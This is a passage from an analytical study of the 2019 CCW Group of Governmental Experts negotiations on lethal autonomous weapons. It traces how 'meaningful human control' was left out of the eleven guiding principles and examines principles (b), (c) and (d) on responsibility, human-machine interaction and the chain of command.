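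The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) added a technical argument for human control, based on experience with civilian machines such as industrial robots and autopilots. It distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how well its user can foresee what it will do in a particular situation). A weapon that rarely fails can still be unpredictable, because its surroundings trigger it and the user does not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. To supervise it, an operator needs awareness of the situation and the time and means to intervene. The ICRC considered supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements", but did not think they were enough, in part because operators tend to trust automated systems too much.

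ICRAC's criteria were the most demanding. Ideally, in every attack, a commander or operator would be fully aware of the target area and able to react to any changes since the planning. Someone would think actively about each target, with enough time to consider its nature, whether attacking it was necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm. Every attack could also be suspended or aborted quickly. ICRAC drew on research into how people supervise machines. Sharkey (2018) had used that research in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* to work out which levels of control could keep an attack lawful. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) similarly wanted control over target selection and engagement "for each individual attack", and wanted to prohibit weapons without it.

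In March 2019, Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg listed four features that would each be a serious concern in a lethal weapon: the ability to complete a targeting cycle without human intervention, the ability to switch itself into lethal mode, the ability to redefine its own mission, and an autonomous mode that nobody can interrupt or deactivate.

### The anti-tank shell as a test

Several of these standards are hard to apply to the shell that delegations discussed in August 2018. The crew chooses the target area, but nobody can stop the two submunitions once they start searching, each over a patch 200 metres wide (about three hectares). The description fits the SMArt 155, which the United States had named in its paper as a common weapon programmed to sense categories of target.

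Suppose a battery fires these shells at a wood where scouts have reported enemy tanks. The gunners choose where and when to fire, but not which tank to hit. If the tanks have left and a farmer has driven a tractor in, the farmer's safety depends on whether the sensors can distinguish a tractor from a tank. The gunners could not call back an ordinary shell either, but it would land roughly where they aimed it, without searching for a target.

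The results below follow from the wording of each standard and are not verdicts that these governments and organisations gave themselves.

| Source of the standard | Most relevant requirement | Does the shell meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The weapon carries out the commander's intention | Yes, if it reliably hits tanks |
| Britain, in Kayser and Beck | Limits on targets, range, time and number of attacks | Yes |
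| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Control over selection and engagement in each attack | Depends on what counts as an attack |
| Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, in Kayser and Beck | People can interrupt or deactivate the autonomous mode | No |
| ICRC | Supervision and the ability to deactivate | No |
| ICRAC | Awareness, deliberation and a way to abort every attack | No, at least on aborting |

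The campaign's standard is difficult to apply because it is unclear how much counts as one "attack". The United States pointed out in 2019 that firing a weapon may be only part of what IHL treats as an attack. If the whole bombardment of the wood is one attack, the crew controlled it, but if each submunition strike is a separate attack, a sensor selected the target.

This is why opponents could fear that a rule on control would condemn weapons that states had already accepted. The person who presented this shell, which had passed its legal reviews, even argued that its precision made it less destructive than a conventional explosive shell, because it fires metal slugs that must hit their target exactly. The shell was not unusual. In 2019 some delegations said that many existing weapons do not allow real-time supervision, and others said that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody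 can intervene.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, an article on the ICRC's blog, pointed out that governments and campaigners usually talk about *maintaining* human control, which assumes that people already have it over present weapons. If control includes the ability to abort an attack, people often do not have it.

Supporters answered that people can also exercise control through the limits they set beforehand. The ICRC said that restricting a weapon's task, environment, operating time and area makes the consequences of using it more predictable, and Austria agreed. Belgium said that a longer operating time and a larger area create more uncertainty between activating a weapon and the attack that results. Luxembourg objected to weapons without limits on their tasks, targets, environment and timeframe.

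The shell does fairly well by this measure. It is built to attack tanks, searches a small area, and destroys itself if it finds nothing, so little can change between the crew's decision and the strike. A drone with the same sensors might circle for six hours over a district ten kilometres across, which is 2,500 times the area the shell searches. Whatever the crew knew at launch about the people in that district may be useless by the time the drone attacks. A rule based on target, area and time could allow the shell and forbid the drone, even though both would recognise a tank in the same way.

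Supporters disagreed on how far such limits could replace the ability to intervene. The ICRC thought they might reduce unpredictability "to some extent" but still wanted a way to deactivate the weapon. In a paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubted that one formula could work for every weapon and every use. They argued that such formulas tend to be too permissive or too restrictive, and they considered the Dutch idea that commanders exercise control while planning an attack too permissive. ICRAC's own three conditions look too restrictive if applied strictly to the shell.

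Even so, the idea of limits gained support. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes three widely accepted forms of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment of use, and through human-machine interaction during use. The crew firing the shell has the first two forms of control but not the third.

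### Legal doubt, vagueness and military options

The omission of "human control" has at least three possible explanations: doubt that the law requires it, the lack of a shared definition, and a wish to keep military options open. These explanations are compatible, and the American papers contain evidence for all three.

The United States put its legal doubts about human control in writing in 2018 and repeated them in 2020. Gill's summary also records that some delegations, which it does not name, saw difficulties with the notion of control. But a government with only legal doubts could have accepted human control as policy in a non-binding text. Estonia more or less did this, denying that any separate legal rule required control but saying that humans must retain it anyway and supporting a political document. The United States opposed even a political declaration, so its legal doubts are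 unlikely to be the whole reason it resisted including human control.

States on different sides of the treaty debate complained about the lack of a definition. The United States said that "divergent interpretations" of control could hinder the discussion. The Netherlands favoured meaningful human control, but did not think a binding obligation was feasible while states disagreed about the concept. Switzerland was open to a treaty in principle, but asked how such a rule would work in practice. In his 2019 summary, Gjorgjinski wrote that delegations had no understanding of control that all of them found useful and unproblematic. They also had not decided whether a rule should require direct human control and list exceptions, or set a looser standard such as "meaningful" control and add specific prohibitions. The first version would allow the shell only under an exception, while the second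 would allow it unless it failed the looser standard or fell under one of the prohibitions.

However, the group had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons either, and it still adopted ten principles about them. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the term with a "constructive ambiguity" that may even help to bridge the positions of different states. The term was risky because of how it might be interpreted later. Few people would read "human responsibility" as outlawing an existing weapon, but "meaningful human control" could do so if ICRAC's reading prevailed. That possibility mattered most to states that had such weapons or wanted them.

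The wish to keep military options open is harder to prove, since governments rarely give it as their reason. The United States came close when it wrote that its directive reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting. It also expected more situations to arise in which autonomous functions would be more appropriate than manual control. This position need not be cynical, since the US delegation had already defended the technology on humanitarian grounds in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), and a government that believes this argument has good reason to resist a rule against the technology.

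For other countries the evidence is weaker. Britain predicted that a treaty would not win over the states best able to exploit the technology, but did not say that it was one of them. Kayser and Beck think that European states with advanced armed forces are wary of limiting their options. This is plausible, but it is a campaigning organisation's judgement of their motives. The evidence on Russia is little more than its interest in military uses and its opposition to any new measure.

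Military interests also explain the opposition to a treaty better than they explain the missing phrase. France and Britain have advanced armed forces and did not want to negotiate binding rules, yet both were willing to discuss human control. The United States was not, and under the consensus rule one state's objection was enough to keep the phrase out. Kayser and Beck report that certain states later blocked the term in the group's 2019 report, but they do not name those states.

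## How the eleventh principle was agreed in 2019

The expert group began 2019 with ten principles and by late August had added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, but it still had not agreed on human control. It met formally for only seven days, from 25 to 29 March and on 20 and 21 August. Gjorgjinski also held informal consultations in May, June and August. Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, describes them as an attempt to make up for the lost days. For these consultations he wrote a series of non-papers, informal drafts that committed no state.

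### The March session

Gjorgjinski left the usual general debate out of the programme because, according to his summary for the UN, delegations had asked for an "outcome-oriented" discussion. He added an agenda item on the challenges that autonomous weapons might pose to IHL. The opening paragraph of the 2018 principles had mentioned these challenges. He also proposed questions for delegations to answer, including whether autonomy belongs to a weapon as a whole or to its separate functions. Delegations that addressed this question said that navigation, for example, could be autonomous while target selection was not.

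According to Digital Watch, there was a "strong proposal" on the first morning to spend less time on the human element and to delete the questions, on the ground that they would affect the time for substantive discussion. The group kept the questions and included them as an annex to its report. Thirty delegations and organisations spoke about the human element on Tuesday, 26 March, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Delegations discussed it again informally that Friday.

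The group also discussed what it should eventually produce. The familiar options were a treaty, a political declaration and no new measures. A new proposal was to follow the Montreux Document of 2008, which compiles the existing law on private military companies together with good practices for states. Another proposal was to set up working groups of legal, technical and military experts, whose findings would help states develop the principles further. Neither proposal would have created new legal obligations. Gjorgjinski's June draft contained both working groups and "best practices".

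### How conclusions became candidate principles

Reaching Critical Will dates the first non-paper to 19 May and the second to 19 June. In the May paper, Gjorgjinski arranged the proposed conclusions as sub-points under the existing principles, so a conclusion could only elaborate on something states had already accepted. For example, a sentence on human-machine interaction might have gone under principle (b), to help explain how people retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons.

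In June he changed the structure slightly and offered some of the points for discussion as possible new principles. A sentence on human-machine interaction could then stand alone, with the same rank as the principle that IHL applies to all weapons. States would repeat it whenever they repeated the list, whereas few people would look up a sub-point in a report. This gave supporters of human control more to gain from the wording and opponents more reason to resist it.

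This exercise produced only one new principle. Gjorgjinski still thought the two drafts were useful, because they showed how closely the new conclusions matched the principles. He suggested that states could use these matches as one way to start "operationalizing" the principles, that is, putting them into practice nationally and cooperating with one another on this.

Wareham (2019), in *Intervention by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, counted more than fifty states at the consultation on 28 June. The draft ran to six pages, with four paragraphs of recommendations, and she thought only paragraph 14 mattered. Under that paragraph, the group would spend another two years "work[ing] towards developing a framework". It also referred to a "normative instrument", which puzzled her because such an instrument would apparently not be legally binding. She also asked what the proposed working groups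 would do if nobody had settled their goal.

The campaign, which demanded a treaty, declined to comment on the rest of the draft because it regarded more guiding principles as "completely insufficient". As a result, a coalition of 112 organisations, all in favour of meaningful human control, suggested no wording for the new principles at a meeting where the wording was still open.

### "Human control" from draft to draft

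Gjorgjinski's next draft is dated 9 August. In *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, given on 15 August, Wareham (2019) credited him with a text that catered to the group's "diversity of views" but called the proposed measures inadequate.

At the last informal consultation, on Monday, 19 August, Peter Asaro, the vice-chair of ICRAC, complained that the current draft did not mention "human control", let alone "meaningful human control". He presumably meant the 9 August version, since Gjorgjinski did not table the next one until that night. Asaro also reminded the Chair that states had developed the principles to guide the group's discussions and had never meant them to be the outcome (Asaro 2019, *ICRAC Statement at Informal Consultations of the August 2019 CCW GGE*).

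The draft that Gjorgjinski tabled on Monday night did contain the term. According to Acheson, it recommended that the group meet for thirty days over the next two years to seek common understandings of human control and examine the legal, technological and military aspects of the weapons. The next day Wareham, in *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*, welcomed a "new reference to human control" in paragraph 24(d) of the recommendations, which is probably the same passage.

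Human control therefore came back only as a topic for later meetings. A state that accepted paragraph 24(d) would have agreed to discuss human control, but not that the law required it or that it was desirable. The adopted report puts its paragraphs in a different order, and its paragraph 24 concerns military uses of the technology.

The reference to "human control" was probably deleted during the night of Tuesday, 20 August. Earlier versions of the document had listed possible subjects for the legal, technological and military work, and Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons*, reports that this guidance vanished "sometime Tuesday night". Gjorgjinski's summary confirms that delegations could not agree on the details of separate work streams and settled for giving each aspect some official days. Acheson adds that "human control" was removed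 "early" and never returned. That fits a deletion on Tuesday night, but "early" could also mean that Gjorgjinski had removed the term from one of the spring drafts.

| Text | Where "human control" stood |
|---|---|
| Non-paper of 9 August | Absent, according to Asaro |
| Draft of 19 August, tabled at night | In paragraph 24(d) of the recommendations, as a topic for future meetings |
| Drafts of 21 August | Probably gone, along with the guidance on the work streams |
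| Report adopted on 22 August | Absent, according to Acheson |
| Chair's summary of 8 November | Present, as the view of many delegations |
| Principles and mandate of November 2019 | Absent |

The summary is again the exception because it did not need anyone's consent. In it, Gjorgjinski wrote that many delegations considered meaningful human control necessary for compliance with IHL, and that some still questioned whether the term was useful.

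The campaign had noticed a longer trend. In *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots*, published on 20 August, Wareham (2019) wrote that "human control" was "gradually being written out of the CCW lexicon". She listed the weaker terms replacing it: human judgment, human element, human-machine interaction and human responsibility. Human responsibility is now in principle (b) and human-machine interaction in principle (c).

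### Who objected and who tried to restore the term

According to Acheson, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every reference to human control, most strongly to including it in the new principle. They accepted "consideration of the human element", a phrase close to the one that had been on the group's agenda since 2018. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to put "human control" back into the text and failed.

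The French and British objections are surprising. Britain had put "human control" in the title of its paper a year earlier, and the political declaration that France proposed with Germany was supposed to affirm the need for human control. Acheson also finds the French position strange, and quotes the French defence minister, who had said that year that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that escaped "any form of human control".

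One possible explanation is that a government can define "human control" for itself in its own papers, but not in a text that eighty other governments will interpret. The French minister's sentence is also easier to accept than a rule, because it excludes only machines under no control at all. Acheson may also have heard two delegations question the wording and taken this for opposition to the whole concept. Reaching Critical Will's list shows that all four states spoke on 21 August, but not what they said, and Gjorgjinski's summary does not name the delegations that had doubts. The American objection is the best documented, because the United States had put it in writing the year before.

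In the early hours of Thursday, 22 August, the US delegation said it would be open to discussing human control in future. Austria, Germany, Brazil, Chile and others replied that they therefore expected the subject to be a key focus in 2020. The concession was modest, because CCW delegations had been discussing the term since 2014, and Acheson notes that the Americans still called the concept extremely problematic. Paragraph 24(d) would have put much the same offer in writing. By keeping the offer oral, the United States avoided a mandate that singled out human control, and the mandate that states adopted in November does not mention it.

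### Russia's changes

Russia took no part in the informal consultations, according to Acheson. On 20 August it was the first delegation to speak on the conclusions, and it brought a long list of changes to both the conclusions and the recommendations. It wanted to delete every reference to human control, ethics and morality, and objected to mentioning any international law other than IHL. It also tried to make specific weapons the subject of the text instead of "emerging technologies", the term the group had used for years. In earlier reports, Russia had accepted much of the language it now opposed.

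Russia lost little by staying away from the consultations. They had no power to decide anything, so a state that skipped them kept its veto. The other delegations had been making concessions to one another since May, and Russia could treat the result as an opening offer. Less than two days remained, and the group could not finish without Russia's consent. According to Acheson, Russia had also insisted on the short formal session that made the consultations necessary.

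On Wednesday, 21 August, delegations went through the draft report section by section. Russia asked for changes in every paragraph of the conclusions and recommendations, and the secretariat or the Chair's team had to show the document on a screen with the edits marked. The list of speakers for the final reading of the conclusions has 36 entries, including five from Russia and four from Costa Rica. These two countries account for four of the last five entries. The meeting ended at 03:08 on Thursday.

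Russia did not get everything it wanted. The final report still mentions ethics and international law, although Acheson found no reference to human rights or human dignity in it. Principle (c) still refers to emerging technologies and requires compliance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL", so it covers more than IHL. On these points Russia was asking the group to abandon wording it had agreed in 2018. Supporters of human control were in a weaker position because they wanted to add a term that the group had never adopted as its own.

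### The deleted words on gender and racial bias

Some wording on biased data also disappeared during the August negotiations, although apparently no one had objected to it. Developers train some targeting software on large sets of examples. If the examples omit or misrepresent certain groups of people, the software may make more mistakes about those groups. An earlier draft said that data sets might "diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". The adopted report mentions possible bias in data sets but leaves out these words.

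Ireland and South Africa asked why the passage had been removed, since no delegation had opposed it. According to Acheson, they received no real answer. Gjorgjinski's own summary still includes the words and adds that such bias could affect a party's compliance with IHL, so he evidently thought the subject was relevant. He may have removed the passage to shorten the text, or because he expected an objection that nobody had yet made in public.

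The two deletions had different causes, though both sets of words ended up in the summary. Supporters could not restore "human control" because the United States and others openly refused it. No delegation openly supported deleting the words on bias, and two asked about the deletion. An omission from a consensus text is therefore not always evidence of a veto. The drafter also decides what to cut, and delegations that want the words back have to use scarce time on them.

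Acheson goes further and concludes that the process favours military powers and Western states. Critics also attacked weapons reviews in August, but the Chair insisted on keeping them because they had wide support and states had discussed them at length. Acheson argues that human control had at least as much support and was still dropped. The comparison is fair on numbers, but weapons reviews had been among the principles since 2018, so their critics were trying to reopen an agreed text. The dispute over human control also did not divide the West from other countries, since Austria and Germany wanted to discuss it and Russia was among those that refused. The evidence for a bias towards military powers is better, since the Chair had Russia's edits put on a screen, while the question from Ireland and South Africa had no effect.

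### Where the wording of principle (c) came from

The group inserted the new principle as (c), directly after the one on human responsibility, so the eight that followed each moved down a letter. Under principle (c), human-machine interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. When states decide the "quality and extent" of this interaction, they should consider factors including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities.

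Little of this was new. The term "human-machine interaction" comes from the group's 2017 conclusions and had been on its agenda since then. Kayser and Beck describe the addition to the principles as an "extra element" that repeats the title of the agenda item. The stages of the life cycle go back to Gill's "sunrise" slide. Gill had also spoken in 2018 of the quality of the human-machine interface, and the second sentence of the principle uses the word "quality" too.

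The factors in that sentence have a more telling parallel in the March statements that Kayser and Beck collected. Bulgaria said that the "extent and type of human control" depended on the operational environment, the nature of the system and its intended use. Estonia likewise said that the nature of control would depend on the weapon's characteristics and the environment. In his summary, Gjorgjinski recorded the same point about the "appropriate level of control". Principle (c) makes almost the same statement about interaction. No published account shows that he took the sentence from these governments, and others may have said something similar. But changing the subject from control to interaction could plausibly have made such a sentence acceptable to all sides.

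SIPRI says the new principle reflects the growing attention to human control. That is right about its origin, since there would have been little demand for an eleventh principle without the debate on control. But opponents of the term "meaningful human control" could also accept the principle. The United States had used "Human-Machine Interaction" in the title of its own 2018 paper.

The group also recommended dropping "possible" from "Possible Guiding Principles". This made the list look more settled than it had in 2018, but states kept the phrase "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" in the opening paragraph. As Article 36 (2019) pointed out, principle (c) was the only paragraph the group had added in a year.

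### The brackets around "development"

The August report left two matters in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. The High Contracting Parties were to decide both in November. The first was the number of meeting days over the next two years, with 20, 25 and 30 as the options. The second was whether to include the word "development" in the group's next task, which Kayser and Beck quote as the "clarification, consideration [and development] of aspects of the normative and operational framework".

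This phrase had changed several times. The June recommendations referred to a "normative instrument" and to developing a framework. The draft of 19 August referred to "clarification and development of normative and operational frameworks". By the end of the session, the text referred to a single framework, limited the group's work to "aspects" of it, and had "development" in brackets.

According to Acheson, the wording was deliberately vague. States that wanted a ban could read "normative and operational frameworks" as a treaty, while others could read it as political guidelines on how militaries may use the weapons, or as something weaker still. The US delegation objected because it was convinced that the phrase could only mean a treaty. "Development" was the most contentious word because it implied producing something new, whereas the group could clarify and consider a framework by discussing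 existing law.

In his summary, dated five days before the November meeting opened, Gjorgjinski described "strong momentum" towards accepting the word and urged the parties to do so. In his own reading of the phrase, the normative part could set limits on autonomy in the critical functions, either as a general rule with exceptions or as a list of prohibitions. The operational part could collect best practices for designing and using weapons within those limits. He suggested spending two-fifths of the official days on legal, technological and military questions in 2020 and the rest on the framework in 2021, with the last fifth reserved for negotiation. These ideas were only his advice, and were much more ambitious than anything the states had agreed.

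### The November endorsement

The parties met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 2019. Gjorgjinski, who had left his diplomatic post in Geneva, presented the report by video. According to Wareham, the vast majority of the states that spoke on the issue supported the "development" of a framework. Russia and the United States still opposed both a treaty and political measures, and argued that existing law was sufficient.

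The parties negotiated their final report behind closed doors, which *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (Acheson, 2019) calls unprecedented. Delegates met in small, crowded rooms without interpreters while the plenary hall stood empty, and several governments protested. The advocacy groups that had reported on the August debate could not attend, so they could not record who conceded which point. The Arms Control Association mentions only "considerable debate" before the parties adopted the report by consensus.

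The United Nations report of the meeting shows that the parties removed the brackets around "development" and kept the word, so the group's recommendations could cover developing parts of the framework as well as clarifying and considering them. The parties gave the group ten meeting days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021, with the exact number to be decided a year later. The total could therefore still be from 20 to 30 days, the same range that the group had left open in August.

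It is unclear why Russia and the United States accepted "development" after resisting it in August, but they may have concluded that they were giving up little. The group's basic task was still to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", and it still had to adopt its reports by consensus, so either country could block any development it disliked. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a later overview for SIPRI, Bruun paraphrases the new task as "possibly further developing" aspects of the framework, which is roughly what the text committed the group to.

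The parties gave the principles more weight than the rest of the group's work. They used the neutral phrase "took note" for the group's report and its conclusions and recommendations, but they decided "to endorse" the eleven principles and printed them in an annex to their own report. They had "welcomed" the group's conclusions in 2017, but in 2019 they openly approved only the principles, so the passages on the human element elsewhere in the group's report had a lower standing than principle (c).

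Under the new mandate, the group was also to consider the principles, its conclusions from 2017, 2018 and 2019, and its work on legal, technological and military aspects, and to use all of these as a basis for its recommendations to the 2021 Review Conference. The group could also "further develop and elaborate" the principles, so supporters of human control could propose it again, either as an elaboration of principle (c) or as a separate principle. The parties chose Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia to chair the group in 2020 and scheduled its ten days of meetings for June and August.

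## What the principles say about responsibility and human-machine interaction

The eleven principles take up one page of the United Nations report that the High Contracting Parties adopted in November 2019. An introductory paragraph, the *chapeau*, governs how to read them. Its references to international law and ethics concern "the continued work of the Group". A delegation that refused to discuss ethics at the Group's meetings in Geneva would therefore contradict the chapeau, but a government that ignored ethics when building an autonomous weapon would not.

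The chapeau also keeps the words "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which leave states free to seek different rules later. Principles (i) and (j) likewise concern "potential policy measures", meaning measures still to come. A good part of the list is therefore advice to diplomats rather than a code of conduct for armies.

The list has no legal force of its own, since no government signed or ratified it. None of the eleven principles identifies who has to act, and only principle (e) mentions states. The strongest verb, "must", appears only in (b), (d) and (e).

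### The eleven principles and existing law

| Principle | Subject | Operative wording | Does it restate existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL and autonomous weapons | "continues to apply" | Yes |
| (b) | Human responsibility for decisions to use weapons | "must be retained" | In part |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction | "should ensure" compliance | In part: compliance is a legal duty, but no treaty prescribes this means |
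| (d) | Accountability and the chain of command | "must be ensured" | Largely |
| (e) | Weapons reviews | "determination must be made" | Yes, for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| (f) | Hacking, terrorism and proliferation | "should be considered" | No |
| (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation | "should be part of" the development cycle | No, though it overlaps with weapons reviews |
| (h) | Using the technology to uphold the law | "Consideration should be given" | No |
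| (i) | Treating machines as people | "should not be anthropomorphized" | No |
| (j) | Peaceful uses | "should not hamper" | No |
| (k) | The CCW as a forum | "offers an appropriate framework" | No |

It is fairly clear that States used firm verbs where they already had legal obligations and soft ones where they did not, although lawyers could dispute some entries in the last column. Principles (d) and (e) refer to those obligations with the phrases "in accordance with applicable international law" and "in accordance with States' obligations". Principle (b) is the only one that uses "must" without such a reference, which makes it the firmest commitment on the list that does not expressly rely on existing law.

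The reference to states' obligations in (e) matters to the United States. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) notes that the country has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not regard the protocol's article on weapons reviews as customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States reviews its weapons anyway and calls this good practice. Because (e) applies "in accordance with" the obligations a state already has, it does not change them.

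Principles (f) and (h) only call for certain issues to be considered. A defence ministry could satisfy (f) by discussing how an enemy might feed false data to a weapon's sensors and then deciding to do nothing about it. Principle (g) goes a little further, since it makes risk assessment part of designing, testing and deploying "any weapons systems", autonomous or not. Principle (k) describes the CCW as *an* appropriate framework, so a state can affirm the principle and still take the subject to the General Assembly. The American commentary instead calls the expert group *the* appropriate forum.

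Principle (i) mostly affects how people argue. The rule of proportionality does not bind an autonomous weapon, so a critic is mistaken to object that the weapon cannot apply it. The better objection is that a commander who uses the weapon may be unable to apply the rule. It draws attention back to what the commander knows and can do, which is the main thing missing from (b).

### Principle (b): who answers for a decision

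Responsibility, accountability, interaction and control are easy to confuse, and delegates sometimes used the first two interchangeably. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 SIPRI study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, uses "responsibility" to cover a person's legal duties and expected conduct, along with moral and ethical considerations, and "accountability" to cover liability and legal consequences.

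Suppose a naval ship runs aground at night while the captain is asleep. The captain was responsible for the ship throughout and will be accountable to an inquiry. The officer on the bridge was interacting with the autopilot by reading its display and entering a course. Control would have meant being able to turn the ship before it hit the rocks. The captain is equally responsible whether the officer had that control or the steering had jammed and nobody did.

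Principle (b) concerns the captain's kind of responsibility. States affirmed that people must retain it for "decisions on the use of weapons systems" because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That reason is sound, since no court can try a machine and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court applies only to natural persons. It implies that a human being has to answer for the decision, but not that this person understood the weapon, saw the target or could have stopped the attack.

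Principle (b) covers human responsibility for decisions to use a weapons system, which is narrower than the responsibility for "the use of force" that states wrote of elsewhere in the 2018 United Nations report. Someone may decide to use a weapon hours before it applies any force. An officer who switches on an autonomous weapon has plainly made such a decision. The two sides disagreed about whether the weapon's later selection of one vehicle over another involves a further human decision, but states holding either view can affirm (b).

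Under principle (b), commanders who launch the same weapon are equally responsible, however much they know about it. A commander who has read the test reports, knows that the sensor confuses buses with army trucks in heavy rain, and has checked the forecast is as responsible as one who signs the order without checking anything. The principle's wording gives no reason to prefer the first commander. A rule on control would have to state what a commander must know before launching.

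Boulanin and colleagues describe three views of who may carry out the duties in IHL. The first is that only humans can make the judgements the law requires. The second is that the law is mainly about avoiding unlawful effects, so machine processes could in theory take over some of the work. The third is that only people carry the duties, but they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when this is likely to reduce harm. States holding any of these views could accept (b), because it deals with human responsibility and leaves open how far people may hand over the task of complying.

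Principle (b) also leaves open how many people are responsible. Its second sentence extends the principle to the "entire life cycle" of a weapon, which brings in engineers, testers and procurement officials. Some states and experts want a single commander to bear responsibility for using an autonomous weapon. Others accept that responsibility may be shared by everyone who contributes to an attack. Critics of sharing it argue that it leaves nobody fully responsible. Defenders answer that armed forces already make decisions in layers, and that this works as long as it is clear who decides what. Both arguments are reasonable, and the phrase "human responsibility" is compatible with either view.

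Principle (b) also does not guarantee that anyone will be punished. The American commentary holds designers, developers, procurement officials, commanders and operators responsible for any of their own decisions that IHL governs. It adds that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time, and that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL. A weapon could therefore kill civilians without anyone being guilty of anything, even though everyone involved remained responsible in the sense of (b). Under the Rome Statute, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove against someone who honestly trusted a tested system.

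A state is easier to hold responsible than an individual. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a state can be responsible for any breach of IHL, including a failure to act, and not just for grave crimes. It is presumptively responsible if its agents failed to foresee harm that they reasonably could have foreseen, but probably not if the harm was a true accident. With autonomous weapons, it is difficult to establish which occurred, because investigators may be unable to tell whether the user or the technology caused the harm. Some experts would avoid this problem through strict liability, under which the state pays whatever the cause, but nothing in principle (b) suggests that approach.

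The principle does prevent anyone who has affirmed it from defending an unlawful attack by blaming the machine. This is useful, especially as weapons become more complicated and blaming them becomes more tempting. But it applies to arguments made after an attack, and supporters of human control were mainly concerned with what happens before and during one.

### Principle (c): interaction without a minimum

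Principle (c) comes closer to addressing that concern. Its first sentence says that human-machine interaction should ensure legal compliance, and its second lists factors to consider in determining the "quality and extent" of that interaction, such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

"Interaction" is broad enough to include watching a video feed with a hand on the abort switch, writing the targeting software, testing it on a range, entering coordinates before launch, and even switching the weapon on. Under principle (c), it "may take various forms" and occur at "various stages", so none of it has to happen at the moment of attack. The organisation Article 36 noted that the reference to "operational context" implies that some interaction should take place when people can take the context into account, but the phrase could mean a particular mission or simply that the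 weapon will be used at sea.

Principle (c) is less specific than an academic proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who suggested defining human control through a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part would state what kind of shared control the law requires in that situation, chosen from five levels, from the most human control to the least. The second sentence of (c) is a fair start on the "if" part, but it has no "then" part. A commander can learn from it that a crowded city and a self-guiding weapon are both relevant, but not what kind of control they require.

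The first sentence of principle (c) calls for enough human-machine interaction to comply with the law, but lawyers disagree about how much that is. Boulanin and colleagues, who spent a year on the question, found no general answer in IHL to what type and degree of interaction it requires. Lawyers who think that the law regulates effects will accept any mixture of people and machines that avoids unlawful harm, while those who think it also demands human evaluation will not.

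The rule of precautions, for example, obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Some states and experts infer that someone must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to call it off. Others reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that the first reading could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. Each group can argue that its own reading is the compliance that (c) requires.

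Principle (c) can be made more specific without settling this dispute. Boulanin and colleagues argue that to respect IHL, people must be able to foresee reliably whether a weapon's effects would be unlawful, limit its operation and effects as the law requires, and trace what it did back to particular human beings. These conditions would exclude a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict, even if its users documented everything carefully. A state could adopt them as its reading of (c), but the principle does not oblige it to. SIPRI and the ICRC (2020) examined the same practical question of what type and degree of human control people need. Their project included an expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, two months before states agreed on (c).

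Principle (c) does not mention ethics. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that Austria, Brazil and Mexico were among the states that regretted its omission in the 2019 debate. These states held that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force, regardless of what the law permits. Under (c), a government that judged legality by effects could conclude that a very accurate weapon needed very little human-machine interaction, which would not address the ethical objection.

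Principle (c) still rules out treating the human role as irrelevant to legality. It also counts against using one arrangement everywhere, because an army that supervised a weapon in exactly the same way in an empty desert and in a town would have trouble explaining how it had considered the operational context.

### Principle (d): the chain of command

The word "control" does appear in principle (d), which requires states to ensure accountability for these weapons, partly by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". In military usage, command and control is the authority commanders have over their forces and the orders, reports and procedures through which they exercise it. The chain runs from headquarters through brigade and battery to the soldier who launches the weapon. "Responsible" also has a legal background in Additional Protocol I, which describes armed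 forces as under a command responsible for the conduct of its subordinates and requires them to have a system of discipline.

A responsible chain of command is control over people and units, while control of an attack is a person's control over a particular strike. Either can exist without the other. A soldier who steals a remotely piloted drone and flies it into a house controls that attack completely, from the choice of target to the last second, but acts outside any responsible chain of command. If a battery launches an autonomous munition on written orders, logs the launch and loses contact a minute later, the chain of command is intact but nobody controls which vehicle the munition hits.

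The practices the United States proposed for carrying out principle (d) are of the first kind. They include a clear operational chain of command, military law and discipline, procedures for reporting and investigating incidents, and punishment where appropriate. Commanders and operators should also train rigorously on a properly tested weapon and follow established doctrine. These are sensible measures, and armies without them tend to commit more crimes. Nearly all of these measures apply before or after an attack.

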